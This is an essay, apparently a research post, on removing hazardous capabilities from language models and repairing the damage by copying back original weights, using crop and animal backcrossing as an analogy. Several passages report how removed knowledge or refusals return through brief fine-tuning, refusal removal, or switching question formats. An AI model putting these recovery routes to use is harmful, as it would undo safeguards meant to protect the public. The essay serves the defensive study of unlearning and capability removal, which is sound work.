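| ToxiGen, toxicity (higher is better) | 81.49 | 42.45 | 77.55 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity (lower is better) | 0.35 | 4.79 | 1.44 |

The researchers did no further training to obtain this recovery. It came with the standard model's weights, as the comparison with Manchuria would lead one to hope.

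In *Luth*, Lasbordes and Gad (2025) got a similar result with French. They trained five small models on French alone and merged each with its base model, giving the French version a share between 0.3 and 0.7. Merging restored the English the models had lost, and they finished 0.8 to 3.2 points above the base models in English and 3.1 to 11.3 points above them in French. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) likewise found that merging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning kept its safety behaviour while improving its performance on the new task.

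Repeated merging provides further evidence. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues, 2024) introduced Branch-and-Merge, a method that divides the training text into slices, trains two copies of a model on different slices, and averages the copies to produce the starting point for the next pair. If each copy's weight changes contain independent random errors, averaging *K* copies reduces the typical error by a factor of √*K*. Averaging also keeps the total change in the weights small, which reduces forgetting. A version of Llama 3 adapted to Bulgarian this way beat Meta's instruction-tuned version by 10.9% in Bulgarian and 1.3% in English.

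Branch-and-Merge never goes back to the original model, though, so in breeding terms it crosses siblings. It shows that several rounds of merging can be harmless, although in other procedures damage builds up from round to round.

All these experiments added an ability. The Chichewa model could lose 40% of its weight changes and keep most of its Chichewa, but a model that loses 40% of the weight changes that removed a harmful capability might regain that capability. Evidence on whether this happens has to come from unlearning experiments.

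### Restoring a model after removal

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) come closest to the full procedure in *Not Every Change Is Necessary*. They took models at successive stages of unlearning by various methods and moved a copy of each back towards the original. This repair generally brought the copy's internal activations closer to the original's and left the forgetting largely intact, but the gain in useful ability varied by method. They call the part of the change they could reverse "recoverable drift".

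They then built a method around this finding. It begins with targeted edits to the weights that weaken each item of unwanted knowledge. To test an edit, they compare the probability the model assigns to the unwanted answer after the relevant question and after a similar question without the crucial link. The edit passes only if it cuts the relevant question's advantage, measured per token, by at least half.

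Recovery then proceeds in rounds. In each round, the researchers train the model to imitate a mixture of its own current predictions and the original model's predictions on unrelated text:

$$q_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\pi_t + \alpha_t\,\pi_0$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current model's predictions and $\pi_0$ is the original's. The mixing share $\alpha_t$ starts at one half, which is also the share a parent contributes in a cross. Each round amounts to a generation of backcrossing with selection, carried out on predictions. The researchers accept the new model only if every item of unwanted knowledge is still below its threshold and the predictions on unrelated text have moved closer to the original's. Otherwise they undo the round and try a smaller step.

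In a test that removed the text of the Harry Potter books from Llama 2, the model's overlap with the books fell from 74.8 to 8.6 on a standard measure, lower than with any of the five other methods. Its MMLU score fell from 46.4 to 43.3, compared with between 37.6 and 42.1 for the other methods. Across three benchmarks, the method preserved an average of 94.2% of the model's other abilities.

The result supports the idea that blunt removal does needless damage and that a developer can repair some of that damage without restoring the removed capability. It does not test backcrossing's main attraction, because Chen and colleagues copy no weights from the original model and compare predictions only on a chosen sample of unrelated text. As with a retain set, any ability the sample misses is unprotected.

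Other recent work uses merging for unlearning without returning to the original in this way. *Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) treats removal as merging in reverse. In each layer, the method estimates which part of the training change serves the forget set, penalises any overlap with the retain set and subtracts the result. Most of the tests use image classifiers, with a preliminary test on a language model of 3 billion weights. A score computed beforehand identifies requests the method cannot handle because the forget and retain sets use the same directions in the model's activations. A breeder would similarly want to know about close linkage before starting a programme.

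*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies merging to unlearning in language models. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) merges separately unlearned image models to keep the result close to the original model after successive removals.

### Why averaging is the wrong kind of inheritance

If a developer unlearns a capability using the task vectors of Ilharco and colleagues, averaging the unlearned model equally with the original gives the same model as halving the scaling factor λ. A developer who has already chosen the best λ therefore gains nothing from the merge.

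The theory of evolution once faced the same problem. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin reviewed Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, when many people thought that offspring were a blend of their parents. Jenkin pointed out that blending would dilute a rare useful variation each time its bearer mated with an ordinary individual, so the variation would fade before selection could spread it. In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher calculated that blending would halve the inherited variation in a population every generation. The variation survives because genes do not blend.

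Averaging weights is blending inheritance. Suppose that unlearning changes the original weights $\theta_0$ by the sum of a needed change *n*, which removes the capability, and needless damage *d*. After *t* equal merges with the original, the weights are

$$\theta_t = \theta_0 + \frac{n + d}{2^t}$$

Each merge halves both the changes that remove the harmful capability and the changes that damage useful ones, so their ratio stays the same. Three merges give the same model as one merge in which the unlearned model has a one-eighth share. Averaging may still help if useful abilities return sooner than the harmful one as the changes shrink, but the developer can then find the best share in a single sweep of different shares, as Zamir and colleagues did.

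Blending also affects the closest explicit use of breeding ideas in model merging. In *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024) compare repeated merging with artificial selection. A developer merges models to get one that is good at both coding and mathematics, just as a breeder crosses plants to get one that is both tall and fruitful. They began with three fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, merged them in pairs, kept the best results and merged again. The highest average score on three tests rose from 66.28 to 68.72 in two generations and then stopped rising.

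To explain this, Hu and colleagues measured the "kinship" of two models, meaning how similar their weight changes are relative to the pretrained model they both come from. The models available for later merges had become closely related, often with a kinship above 0.9, where 1 means the changes match perfectly. They liken this to inbreeding. When they also merged the best model with the one least related to it, the score reached 69.13 by the fifth generation.

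Their aim was to combine abilities, and they had no recurrent parent, so growing similarity was a sign that progress had stalled. A backcross is meant to increase similarity to the recurrent parent while keeping the selected trait.

Other work borrows from breeding and evolution more loosely. *EvoMU* (2026) uses evolutionary search to find better loss functions for unlearning, but it does not cross models. The essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training in general resembles selective breeding more than natural selection, because developers choose the text and tasks that shape the model.

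### Copying whole blocks

A developer can avoid blending by copying whole blocks of weights. A block might be a layer, part of a layer or any other group of weights. Each block in the new model then comes entirely from either the original or the unlearned copy, much as an allele comes from one parent or the other.

Suppose unlearning changed 100 blocks, but the removal depends on only five of them. In each round, the developer restores a random half of the blocks that are still changed, and uses tests to make sure the five needed changes survive. The number of unneeded changes, initially 95, falls by about half each round.

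| Round | Averaging: strength of all 100 changes | Copying: needed changes left | Copying: needless changes left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5 | 95 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 47.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 5 | 23.8 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 5 | 11.9 |

Three rounds of averaging reduce the removal to one eighth of its strength, while three rounds of copying keep it at full strength and leave about 12 needless changes.

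The developer has to test many candidate models, because a random half of the changes includes all five needed ones only about once in 32 attempts. To be 99% sure of getting at least one candidate that keeps all five, the developer would need about 146 candidates in each round. Breeders face similar numbers when they transfer several genes at once. If several candidates pass the tests, the developer can choose the one with the fewest other changes, as a breeder does in background selection.

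Language models can still work after some of their layers are replaced with layers from another copy. Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, trained one copy of a model on English mathematics and another on Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. They then replaced the first and last few layers of the mathematics copy with those of the copy trained on the target language. Across four models and the three languages, the combined models solved 21.5% of mathematics problems in the target language, compared with 19.0% before any of this training and 20.4% for a single model trained on both kinds of data. The gain is small, but layers from separately trained copies evidently worked together. The copies had a common ancestor, as an unlearned model and its original do.

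The example also exposes a weakness in the analogy. Breeding takes many generations because meiosis shuffles chromosomes at random and breeders can't choose where they break. A developer can restore any block at any time, so once they know which five changes matter, they can restore the other 95 in one step.

Even without that knowledge, the developer can start from the unlearned model and restore blocks one at a time instead of in random halves. After restoring each block, the developer tests for the harmful capability and keeps the block restored only if the capability is still absent. In the simple example, this takes 100 tests and leaves exactly the five needed changes. Three rounds with 146 candidates each would take 438 tests and still leave about 12 unneeded changes.

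However, blocks may interact. Suppose unlearning disabled the capability by changing two blocks, and either change is enough on its own. A developer who restores the first block finds that the capability is still absent and leaves the block restored. Restoring the second brings the capability back, so the developer undoes that step. The finished model keeps only one of the two changes, and the order of testing determines which. The procedure therefore tends to remove redundancy and leave only the changes needed to pass the test.

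The hard part is knowing which changes to the weights matter. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) offers some encouragement, because its pruning experiments found that harmful and benign capabilities were separable. But it is disputed whether a developer can find the weights responsible for a particular body of dangerous knowledge.

### Repairing damage or avoiding it

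Some unlearning researchers reject the first step of the procedure. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* draws on eight months of small experiments and argues that avoiding damage to the weights is much better than repairing it later. Training tuned the weights at enormous expense, so careless changes are costly to reverse, and the developer will probably never find everything they disrupted.

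Part of this argument does not apply to backcrossing. The researchers were criticising methods that repair a model by training it further on a retain set. That training has to find good weights again, whereas a developer who kept the original model can copy the old values back exactly. Copying can also repair damage that nobody has noticed, so the difficulty of noticing what went wrong matters less.

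They also found a more serious problem. When they trained a model to stop answering "Paris" to a prompt about the capital of France, it also became less likely to answer "Rome" for Italy, and the effect on "Rome" was about 75% as strong. The training seemed to damage the model's grasp of the word "capital" more than its knowledge of the particular fact. Bluntly removing dangerous biology may likewise work by damaging ordinary biological concepts. If so, the developer would have to choose between a harmful model and a damaged one, however many backcrosses they did, because restoring those concepts would also restore the danger.

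Their remedy, Disruption Masking, limits each step of the removal. They calculate two gradients for every weight, $g_f$ for the removal loss and $g_r$ for the retain loss, and change only the weights for which the two have the same sign. For a small step of size η, the change in the retain loss is approximately

$$\Delta L_r \approx -\eta \sum_{i\,:\,g_{f,i}\,g_{r,i} > 0} g_{f,i}\, g_{r,i}$$

Every term in the sum is positive, so to a first approximation the step cannot make the model worse on the retain examples. The researchers combined this with a technique that repeatedly draws the unwanted capability back out during removal, so training can keep acting on it. The combination beat the best earlier method they tested by 40%.

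*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) also supports making limited changes. Its method changes only the parts of the model that appear to cause the unwanted capability. When models started from roughly equal WMDP scores of 40%, the capability generally came back more slowly after this method than after less selective ones, though strong enough intervention still restored it.

Bandarkar and Peng's work gives limited support to the opposite approach. While training models on English mathematics, they either froze some weights from the start or let them change and then reset them to their original values. Resetting beat freezing by 0 to 0.7 percentage points, depending on which weights they chose. They suggest that changes which are useless in the finished model can still help training find a good solution. But the models that kept every change scored highest, at 80.1%, and the experiment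 added a skill rather than removing one. The evidence for selective removal is more relevant because it comes from unlearning.

Selective removal and later recovery are compatible. A breeder can use a lower dose of mutagen and still backcross, and Chen and colleagues combined targeted edits with later recovery. Selective removal would leave the developer with fewer needless changes to sort through, but some would remain because Disruption Masking can protect only what the retain examples cover.

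## The case against: useful and harmful capabilities share the same weights

Copying original weights back into an unlearned model helps only if the needless changes can be separated from the needed ones. Breeders face the same condition, which depends on whether two traits occur together because of linkage or pleiotropy.

A crossover can separate linked genes but not the effects of a single gene. *Resolving Cattle GWAS Loci* notes that in cattle, a truly pleiotropic allele, which affects more than one trait, may bring its other effects along with the wanted one. Allard's formula gives the chance of losing a bad gene near a wanted one, where *p* is the chance that one meiosis separates them. If a single gene has both the good and bad effects, *p* is zero, and no number of backcrosses will remove one effect and keep the other.

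Sceptics of removal think that a language model's weights are largely pleiotropic, meaning that the same weights support several capabilities. The weights that help a model explain how vaccines work may also help it explain how a virus evades them, so restoring those weights would restore both abilities.

Linkage and pleiotropy are hard to tell apart because in both cases the breeder sees two traits that keep appearing together. If the traits have separated in none of 3,000 offspring, the breeder can conclude with 95% confidence only that *p* is below about 0.1%. *Linkage Relationships Among Multiple QTL for Horticultural Traits and Late Blight* describes such a case in tomatoes. Stretches of wild tomato DNA that gave resistance to the disease late blight also seemed to affect traits such as how long a plant takes to mature. A finer map showed that some of these associations were probably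 due to linkage. The researchers would have needed thousands more plants to settle the others.

Apparent pleiotropy can therefore result from a coarse genetic map. *Genetic basis and network underlying synergistic roots and shoots biomass accumulation*, a study of rice, even describes it as feasible to separate some effects of a single gene by examining individual DNA letters within it. Similarly, a critic of removal needs more than evidence that two capabilities use the same layer of a model, because they might use different weights in that layer or use the same weights in different ways.

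### Cotton without its toxin

Cotton seed is rich in oil and protein, but it contains gossypol, a toxin that the plant stores in small glands. *Genetics and Breeding for Glandless Upland Cotton With Improved Yield Potential* (Zhang and Wedegaertner, 2021) reports an industry estimate that removing gossypol adds 20% to the cost of processing the seed.

Breeders found a way to grow cotton without it. *Genetic basis for glandular trichome formation in cotton* describes a mutant, discovered by the breeder McMichael, that has no glands in its seeds or anywhere else above ground. The trait requires two recessive alleles at each of two genes. In each of these alleles, one extra DNA letter probably cuts short a protein that the plant needs to form glands.

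The same protein works in the leaves, where gossypol deters insects, so a plant with harmless seeds also loses this defense in its leaves. Boll weevils generally did no more harm to glandless cotton than to ordinary cotton, but bollworm caterpillars often grew faster and survived better on glandless plants. In New Mexico, beet armyworms survived two to six times as often on a glandless variety as on an ordinary one. Zhang and Wedegaertner consider vulnerability to animals one of the main obstacles to growing glandless cotton commercially. The best glandless lines also yielded 10–20% less than commercial varieties, but the reviewers attribute this to a lack of breeding work, so more crossing and selection could close the gap.

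Crossing cannot restore the leaf glands without also restoring gossypol in the seed, because the normal alleles produce both. Genetic engineers instead silenced a step in gossypol production with a construct active only in the seed. This meets the need identified in *Constitutive and induced insect resistance in RNAi-mediated ultra-low gossypol cottonseed cotton* for a plant with low-gossypol seeds and its other defences unchanged. The mature leaves resisted the African cotton leafworm about as well as before, but the young seed leaves had less gossypol and suffered more damage.

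This solution is more like refusal training than removal. The seed still has working genes for gossypol, and the added construct blocks their effect. That is enough for cotton because nobody gains by disabling the construct, but a person with a copy of a model's weights may have a strong reason to disable its refusals.

### Resistance spread across the chestnut genome

Backcrossing can also fail without pleiotropy if the trait depends on many genes. Chestnut blight, an imported fungus, killed billions of American chestnuts in eastern North America. Chinese chestnuts resist the fungus but don't grow as tall. In 1989 the American Chestnut Foundation began a backcross programme with Chinese chestnut as the donor and a succession of American chestnuts as the recurrent parent. Three backcrosses would produce trees that were 15/16 American on average.

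The plan assumed that a few genes controlled resistance. Early crosses had produced resistant and susceptible trees in a ratio of three to one, which suggested two genes. Later researchers studied a family of fewer than 100 trees and found three regions of the genome that together explained 40% of the variation in how badly the disease affected the trees. Studies that small tend to overestimate the effect of each gene.

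By 2018 the foundation had planted about 64,000 descendants of the third backcross and discarded most of them for poor resistance. Westbrook, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing genomic selection for blight resistance in American chestnut backcross populations*, read DNA markers in 1,230 of the trees. Trees with more American chestnut ancestry tended to have less resistance. The trees they selected for breeding averaged only 83% American chestnut ancestry, and their resistance was still between that of American chestnuts and first-generation hybrids. A method of predicting resistance from DNA that assumes many genes of small effect did about as well as one that concentrates on the strongest markers, as one would expect if many genes were involved.

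A simple model shows why this defeats backcrossing. Suppose resistance runs from 0 in American chestnuts to 100 in Chinese ones, and depends equally on a very large number of genes. Without selection, a tree's resistance equals its percentage of Chinese ancestry, which falls from 50 in the first hybrids to an average of about 6 after three backcrosses. Selection can improve on that average, but a breeder can't preserve the resistance by keeping one small piece of Chinese DNA and replacing everything else.

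Westbrook, Malukiewicz and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a much larger study, *Genomic approaches to accelerate American chestnut restoration*, published in *Science* in February 2026. They found a genetic correlation of −0.65 between resistance and American ancestry. In the two largest backcross families, only four regions had a detectable effect on resistance, each worth 9 to 11 points on a 100-point scale. At one of the four, the Chinese version reduced resistance. A search across 3,365 trees found 17 markers associated with resistance, which together explained about a quarter of the heritable variation in resistance.

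Westbrook and colleagues therefore recommend recurrent selection, in which breeders cross the best hybrids with one another, select among the offspring and repeat. They now aim for trees that are 70% to 85% American. In their simulations, one more round of selection raised average resistance from 22 to between 65 and 68. Westbrook gave the University of Maryland a more cautious forecast, that resistance would roughly double from its present level in trees with about 75% American ancestry.

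The same study includes a possible case of pleiotropy. Genetic engineers had given an American chestnut a wheat gene for an enzyme that breaks down an acid the fungus uses to attack the tree. Descendants with the gene had 38% shorter cankers than their siblings without it, but grew 22% more slowly. The enzyme may slow growth, in which case crossing can't separate the resistance from the slow growth. But the wheat gene also landed inside a gene that regulates growth, and if that is the cause, engineers could insert the wheat gene somewhere else.

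The earlier example of copying blocks of weights assumed that removal depended on five of 100 changed blocks. If removal depended a little on all 100, as blight resistance depends on many genes, each restored block would bring back some of the harmful capability. The developer would have to compromise, as the chestnut breeders did.

### What a removal has to survive

The best evidence for the sceptics is *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026), a broad test of existing methods for removing capabilities from models with public weights. None of the methods met the requirements set by Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection.

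They set two conditions. Let θ be the edited weights and $D(\theta)$ the damage to capabilities the developer wants to keep. Let $M_f$ be the model's score on the removed capability when a tester uses question format *f*, and let *a* be an attempt to restore the capability within some budget. In slightly simplified notation, a removal succeeds if

$$D(\theta) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{a,\,f}\; M_f\big(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\big) \le \tau$$

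"Cast" means converting the weights to the numerical format people will use. Because the second condition takes a maximum, the capability has to stay below the threshold τ even under the most effective attempt to restore it and in the most revealing question format.

Proud and Fram used harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities. The stand-ins for factual knowledge were 159 geography questions, invented facts about film directors, and material such as Harry Potter. The stand-in for practical skill was the programming language Perl, and they judged success by running the programs the models wrote. The models had between 67 million and 8 billion weights, and most of the main experiments used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

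Perl is a sensible stand-in for a harmful capability because it is closely related to useful ones. A model that loses Perl should still be able to program in Python and in Bash, a language for controlling a computer by text commands, much as a model that loses weapons knowledge should still be able to teach virology. The share of problems solved in each language was allowed to fall by less than 0.10, and the loss on general text was allowed to rise by less than 0.05 nats, the usual unit of loss. A rise of 0.05 nats means that the probability of the correct next token falls by about 5% on average.

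### Removing Perl

The first approach applied RMU, a method that scrambles a model's activations on the forget set, to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. The original model solved 94% of the Perl problems. Its score declined slowly at first and then collapsed, from 45.5% at training step 367 to 11.4% six steps later. A developer who wanted to stop at a chosen level of removal would have had almost no time to act. These step-by-step scores come from a single run on 33 problems, but RepNoise, a method that pushes activations towards random noise, also produced sharp drops within a single step in all eight runs.

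Proud and Fram then varied how many layers they edited, with five runs for each choice. They counted a run as a clean stop if the Perl score fell by at least about half while everything else they measured stayed within the limits. Editing one layer gave a clean stop in all five runs, but editing more gave at most two in five. Film facts were easier to remove, with at least two clean stops in five for every choice of layers.

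The single-layer edit's apparent success at selective removal did not last. All those five models regained at least half of their lost performance after further training on only eight examples. The edit had probably blocked one route to a skill that was still largely intact elsewhere in the model.

Editing every layer removes Perl more thoroughly, but in those runs Bash tended to suffer before Perl was gone. When the researchers tried to stop such edits automatically, three of five runs damaged Bash beyond the limit before they reached the target for Perl. The researchers then added Bash examples to the retain set, and Bash still failed first in all five new runs, so including a neighbouring skill in the retain set is not enough to protect it. Because the two sets of runs were carried out separately, comparing them does not show that the extra examples made things worse.

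We would expect this pattern if Perl and Bash shared weights, but also if the method were too imprecise to separate them, just as two linked genes look like one gene to a breeder with few markers. The single-layer edits that reduced Perl without measurable harm to neighbouring languages are slight evidence against complete sharing.

### Facts that survive in another question format

Some of the edited models could still recognise answers they no longer gave. Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and to give a plausible wrong answer if someone removed the refusal. Both copies refused all 159 questions. The researchers then had a much smaller model suggest answers and asked the edited models whether each was correct. When the right answer was among the suggestions, the edited models chose it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

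But an attacker would have gained little from this. Over all 159 facts, including those for which the small model never suggested the right answer, the edited models chose correctly 83.7% of the time, while taking the small model's most frequent suggestion was correct 85.2% of the time. The experiment shows that the knowledge survived, but the facts were so well known that a weaker model could also supply them.

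RMU left a similar gap between two tests of the same knowledge. After the deepest edits, the models ranked the correct completion of a geographical statement first only 47% to 60% of the time, but when asked to judge the candidates one by one, they gave the true answer the highest probability of "yes" in every case. All 24 versions of this edit had already exceeded the limits on damage to other abilities, so the models lost useful abilities without losing the facts.

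A third test used invented facts about films and a defence meant to make refusals hard to remove. After the researchers removed the refusals, the models named the right director for at most 46% of the questions, but ranked the right director first among four options in 94% to 99% of cases. The size of this gap is uncertain because the researchers used different questions for the two measurements and chose attacks partly for keeping the ranking score high.

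### Edits too small to survive rounding

Making edits smaller to limit the damage can fail because rounding may erase them when the developer saves the model. Developers usually train a model with 32-bit numbers and release it in a 16-bit format called bf16, which rounds each weight to about two or three significant decimal digits. This rounding can erase a change smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. For example, bf16 values near 0.0123 are 0.000061 apart, so a weight changed by 0.00001 rounds back to its starting value.

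In early Perl experiments with two gentle methods, removal was 2.3 to 7.2 times weaker in the saved copies than in the versions still in training, measured by the probability of correct Perl code. A follow-up removal test was inconclusive. The effect was clearer when Proud and Fram restored the skill. The gentlest attempt lost 82% of the regained performance in the 16-bit version, but stronger attempts kept almost all of it, so rounding does not protect a model against having the skill restored.

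Rounding matters for any procedure that makes small changes over many rounds. A developer who tests the 32-bit version in each round might approve a removal that is largely absent from the released model. The number of lost changes doesn't reliably predict the effect on the model's behaviour either. In another experiment, rounding erased 37% to 41% of the intended changes to the weights but hardly affected behaviour. The developer therefore has to test the exact version that people will use.

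### Finding the weights first

Critics of blunt editing would say that Proud and Fram should have found the weights responsible for a capability before changing anything. This step, called localization, plays the same role as the marker map that shows a breeder which stretch of chromosome to keep. Proud and Fram tried four versions of localization.

| Method | What it targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
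| VPD, in a model with 67 million weights | Components into which the method splits the weights | Weak edits left the facts in place, and strong ones damaged other facts or general text |
| tPD, in Qwen3-1.7B | Components found for particular film facts | Accuracy fell from 90% to between 66% and 70% before neighbouring facts suffered |
| PISCES, in Gemma-2-2b | Features linked to a concept, such as Harry Potter | Knowledge returned less than after RMU, but the same was true of several edits to random features |
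| Embedding resets, in a model with 67 million weights | The entries that represent particular names | Recall fell to 6%, but entries from another model brought it back to between 77% and 82% |

The VPD result is the closest to pleiotropy. The method sometimes selected identical components for different facts, so deleting one fact meant deleting the other. But the model was very small and may have had less room to store facts separately, and the researchers fitted the method only once.

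In the PISCES test, several control edits to random features also resisted recovery, although they removed less in the first place. The kind of edit, rather than finding the right features, may therefore have made the removal durable. The controls were incomplete, and Proud and Fram call the result inconclusive.

The embedding experiment resembles a cross because the researchers copied parts of one model into another. The copied parts may have carried knowledge themselves, since they raised recall from 3% to 60% in a model trained without the facts. The method also requires each name to have its own entry in the model's vocabulary, and only 1 of 307 names checked in Qwen3 did.

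Proud and Fram conclude that removal after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". They caution that they tested harmless facts and Perl in small models, and that real weapons work in the largest models may behave differently. Several experiments were exploratory or reused the problems they had used to choose their settings. A larger budget or another question format might have brought back capabilities that failed to return. They attribute the failures of removal to shared weights, but their only direct measurement of the sharing was the overlapping VPD components.

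### LOCUS

*Where, What, and How to Forget*, also from November 2026, does try to measure the overlap. In it, Akash Das and Ishan Roy introduce LOCUS, a selective method that estimates how far a hazardous capability overlaps with useful ones and edits only what does not overlap.

To find the parts of the model that produce the capability, they pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic. They run the model on both and record the activations. Then they take one part of the model, such as a layer, and swap its activations between the two runs. If the model does worse on the hazardous question with the harmless activations in place, that part was necessary for answering it. If the model does better on the harmless question's version of the test with the hazardous activations in place, the part was also sufficient to supply some of the capability. The score for part *l*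 adds the two effects:

$$C_l = C_l^{\text{necessary}} + C_l^{\text{sufficient}}$$

LOCUS keeps the highest-scoring 20% of layers, then of blocks within those layers, then of smaller parts within those blocks. By default, it later fine-tunes only the top 1% of weights in the remaining parts.

The scores are moderately concentrated. In Qwen3-8B, the top 20% of parts accounted for about 58% of the total effect across biology, hacking and chemistry combined. A hazardous capability therefore depends much more on some parts than on others, but a large share of it comes from the rest of the model. This is more encouraging than the case of chestnut blight resistance, but much less encouraging than that of smooth awns.

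The next step measures overlap. One can treat the activations in a part of the model as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Subtracting the activations for a harmless question from those for its hazardous partner gives a direction in that space. The main directions across many pairs form the capability subspace. Activations on general harmless text give a utility subspace in the same way. If $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two subspaces and *r* is the number of capability directions, the overlap is

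$$\Omega = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i$$

An overlap of 0 means the subspaces are at right angles, and an overlap of 1 means the capability subspace lies entirely inside the utility subspace. Das and Roy found overlaps of 0.19 to 0.32 across three models and three hazardous subjects.

Das and Roy regard the overlap they measured as partial separation, which is fair, but it also supports the sceptics. They limited the utility subspace to 64 directions, and the activations they analysed in Qwen3-8B have 4,096 dimensions. An unrelated subspace would overlap with the utility subspace by at most 64/4,096, or about 0.016, on average. The measured overlap is more than ten times as large. It may also be an underestimate, because useful abilities that the 2,048 sample texts did not exercise could lie in directions that the method counts as free.

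LOCUS then removes the shared component from the capability directions. Let *Q* be what is left, and *W* the weights that act on these activations. The edit is

$$W' = W\left(I - \lambda QQ^{\top}\right)$$

When λ is 1, the edit removes the weights' response to the part of their input along *Q* and leaves their response to the rest unchanged. A short round of fine-tuning follows, which, like Disruption Masking, is meant to avoid changes that would harm useful abilities. It does this by removing from each step the directions to which those abilities are most sensitive.

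The projection does not remove directions that a harmful capability shares with useful abilities, so any hazardous knowledge in those directions remains. This may be one reason the WMDP scores stayed well above the 25% expected from guessing.

| Qwen3-8B | Average WMDP score | Useful ability kept | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.1% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Gradient ascent on all weights | 39.8% | 87.4% | 56.8% |
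| LOCUS | 38.9% | 95.8% | 64.9% |

The figure for useful ability is the average score on five general tests, including MMLU, each relative to the original model's score. Applying Das and Roy's formula to their individual results for gradient ascent gives an average of about 79%, so the advantage of LOCUS may be larger than they state. The results for Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-mini were similar.

Two controls suggest that localization contributed to this. Editing the selected parts generally reduced the WMDP score more than editing the same number of random parts, especially when few parts were edited. Leaving localization out of LOCUS also worsened the balance between removal and useful ability more than leaving out any other step. However, when Das and Roy raised the editable share of weights from 1% to 5%, the WMDP score fell by only another 2.4 points, while useful ability fell from 96.1% to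 91.8%.

The capability also partly returned after brief further training on biology questions. The LOCUS version of Qwen3-8B rose from 37.8% to 58.4% on the biology part of WMDP, regaining about three quarters of what it had lost from the original model's 64.8%. The version made by gradient ascent regained almost everything under the same training, and much sooner. Das and Roy therefore claim only that their method makes recovery harder.

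### Why the two results differ

Neither the choice of model nor the depth of removal explains the two papers' different conclusions. Both rely mainly on Qwen3-8B. LOCUS removed about 63% of the original model's WMDP score above guessing, while Proud and Fram aimed to remove at least half of the Perl score and 60% of the usable score on film facts.

WMDP asks the model to pick one of four answers, whereas a Perl program can fail to run because of one small error. A skill like writing Perl may therefore collapse suddenly, while a multiple-choice score would decline gradually. In Proud and Fram's tests, film facts, which are more like WMDP questions, were also easier to remove cleanly than Perl.

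Their limits on damage differ even more. Das and Roy report an average over general tests, while Proud and Fram set a separate limit for each skill closely related to the removed one. The LOCUS results include some related skills. Removing biology from Qwen3-8B lowered the hacking score by only 0.5 points and the chemistry score by 0.6. But these are other hazardous subjects, and the related skill that matters most to a virology teacher is ordinary biology. The paper gives only an overall MMLU score, which would barely change if the model got worse at ordinary biology.

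On general text, LOCUS might have failed Proud and Fram's test. Das and Roy report that perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, rose from 8.42 to 8.91 on a collection of Wikipedia articles. That is a rise in loss of ln(8.91/8.42), or about 0.057 nats, just over the limit of 0.05. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different text. By the same calculation, gradient ascent, a blunter method, added about 0.57 nats, so LOCUS still did far less damage.

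The papers also judge recovery by different standards. Proud and Fram consider a removal broken if the model regains half of what it lost. LOCUS fails by that standard too, although undoing it took more training than the eight examples that restored Perl. Das and Roy compare LOCUS with other methods, and it does better than they do. Proud and Fram did not test LOCUS. Testing it on their Perl task would be the most direct way to settle the disagreement, but nobody appears to have done so.

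Localization therefore seems to help a developer do less damage and slow the capability's return, but neither paper found a part of the model that contains only the harmful capability. So in backcrossing, some of the original weights are probably safe to restore and others are not, with no clear boundary between them. Repeated rounds can recover the safe weights but cannot separate the two capabilities where they depend on the same weights.

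Proud and Fram still plan to test repair. One experiment would make deeper edits and then restore useful behaviour by training the damaged model to imitate a filtered one, which is close to a backcross with the filtered model as the recurrent parent. Another would direct knowledge of a subject into removable weights during training, before the capabilities become mixed. Both plans require the developer to act before or during pretraining, and a developer who already has a good filtered model could release it instead.

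## The case for starting from a model that never had the capability

Starting from a filtered model does not require separating two capabilities that share weights, because the model never learned the harmful one. The halving rule is another reason to start from a clean recurrent parent. If only the donor has a harmful allele, and it is not linked to the wanted gene, repeated backcrosses nearly eliminate it even without testing. In the Dalmatian project, the recurrent parent supplied the harmful allele, so the breeders had to test every litter.

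A developer who keeps returning to the original model is in the same position as the Dalmatian breeders, and probably cannot find a better parent among existing models. Developers pretrain capable language models on similar collections of web text that contain much of the same hazardous material, so these models probably all share the unwanted trait, as Dalmatians do. Unlike a dog breeder, though, a developer can rebuild the parent from scratch without the unwanted trait.

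### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design, with 6.9 billion weights, but differed in how strictly the researchers had filtered the text.

The full filter has two stages. First, a simple program checks each document against a list of technical terms, such as "pathogen", that another language model compiled from the 24,453 papers in the WMDP forget set for biology. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. Second, a classifier, a small model trained to sort text into categories, estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain hazardous biology. The developer discards documents that score above a chosen threshold. Running the classifier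 took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the language model.

O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they filtered the main body of text with the word list alone, which removed 8.4% of documents. They used the classifier only for one version of the model, in a shorter final phase of training on higher-quality text, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

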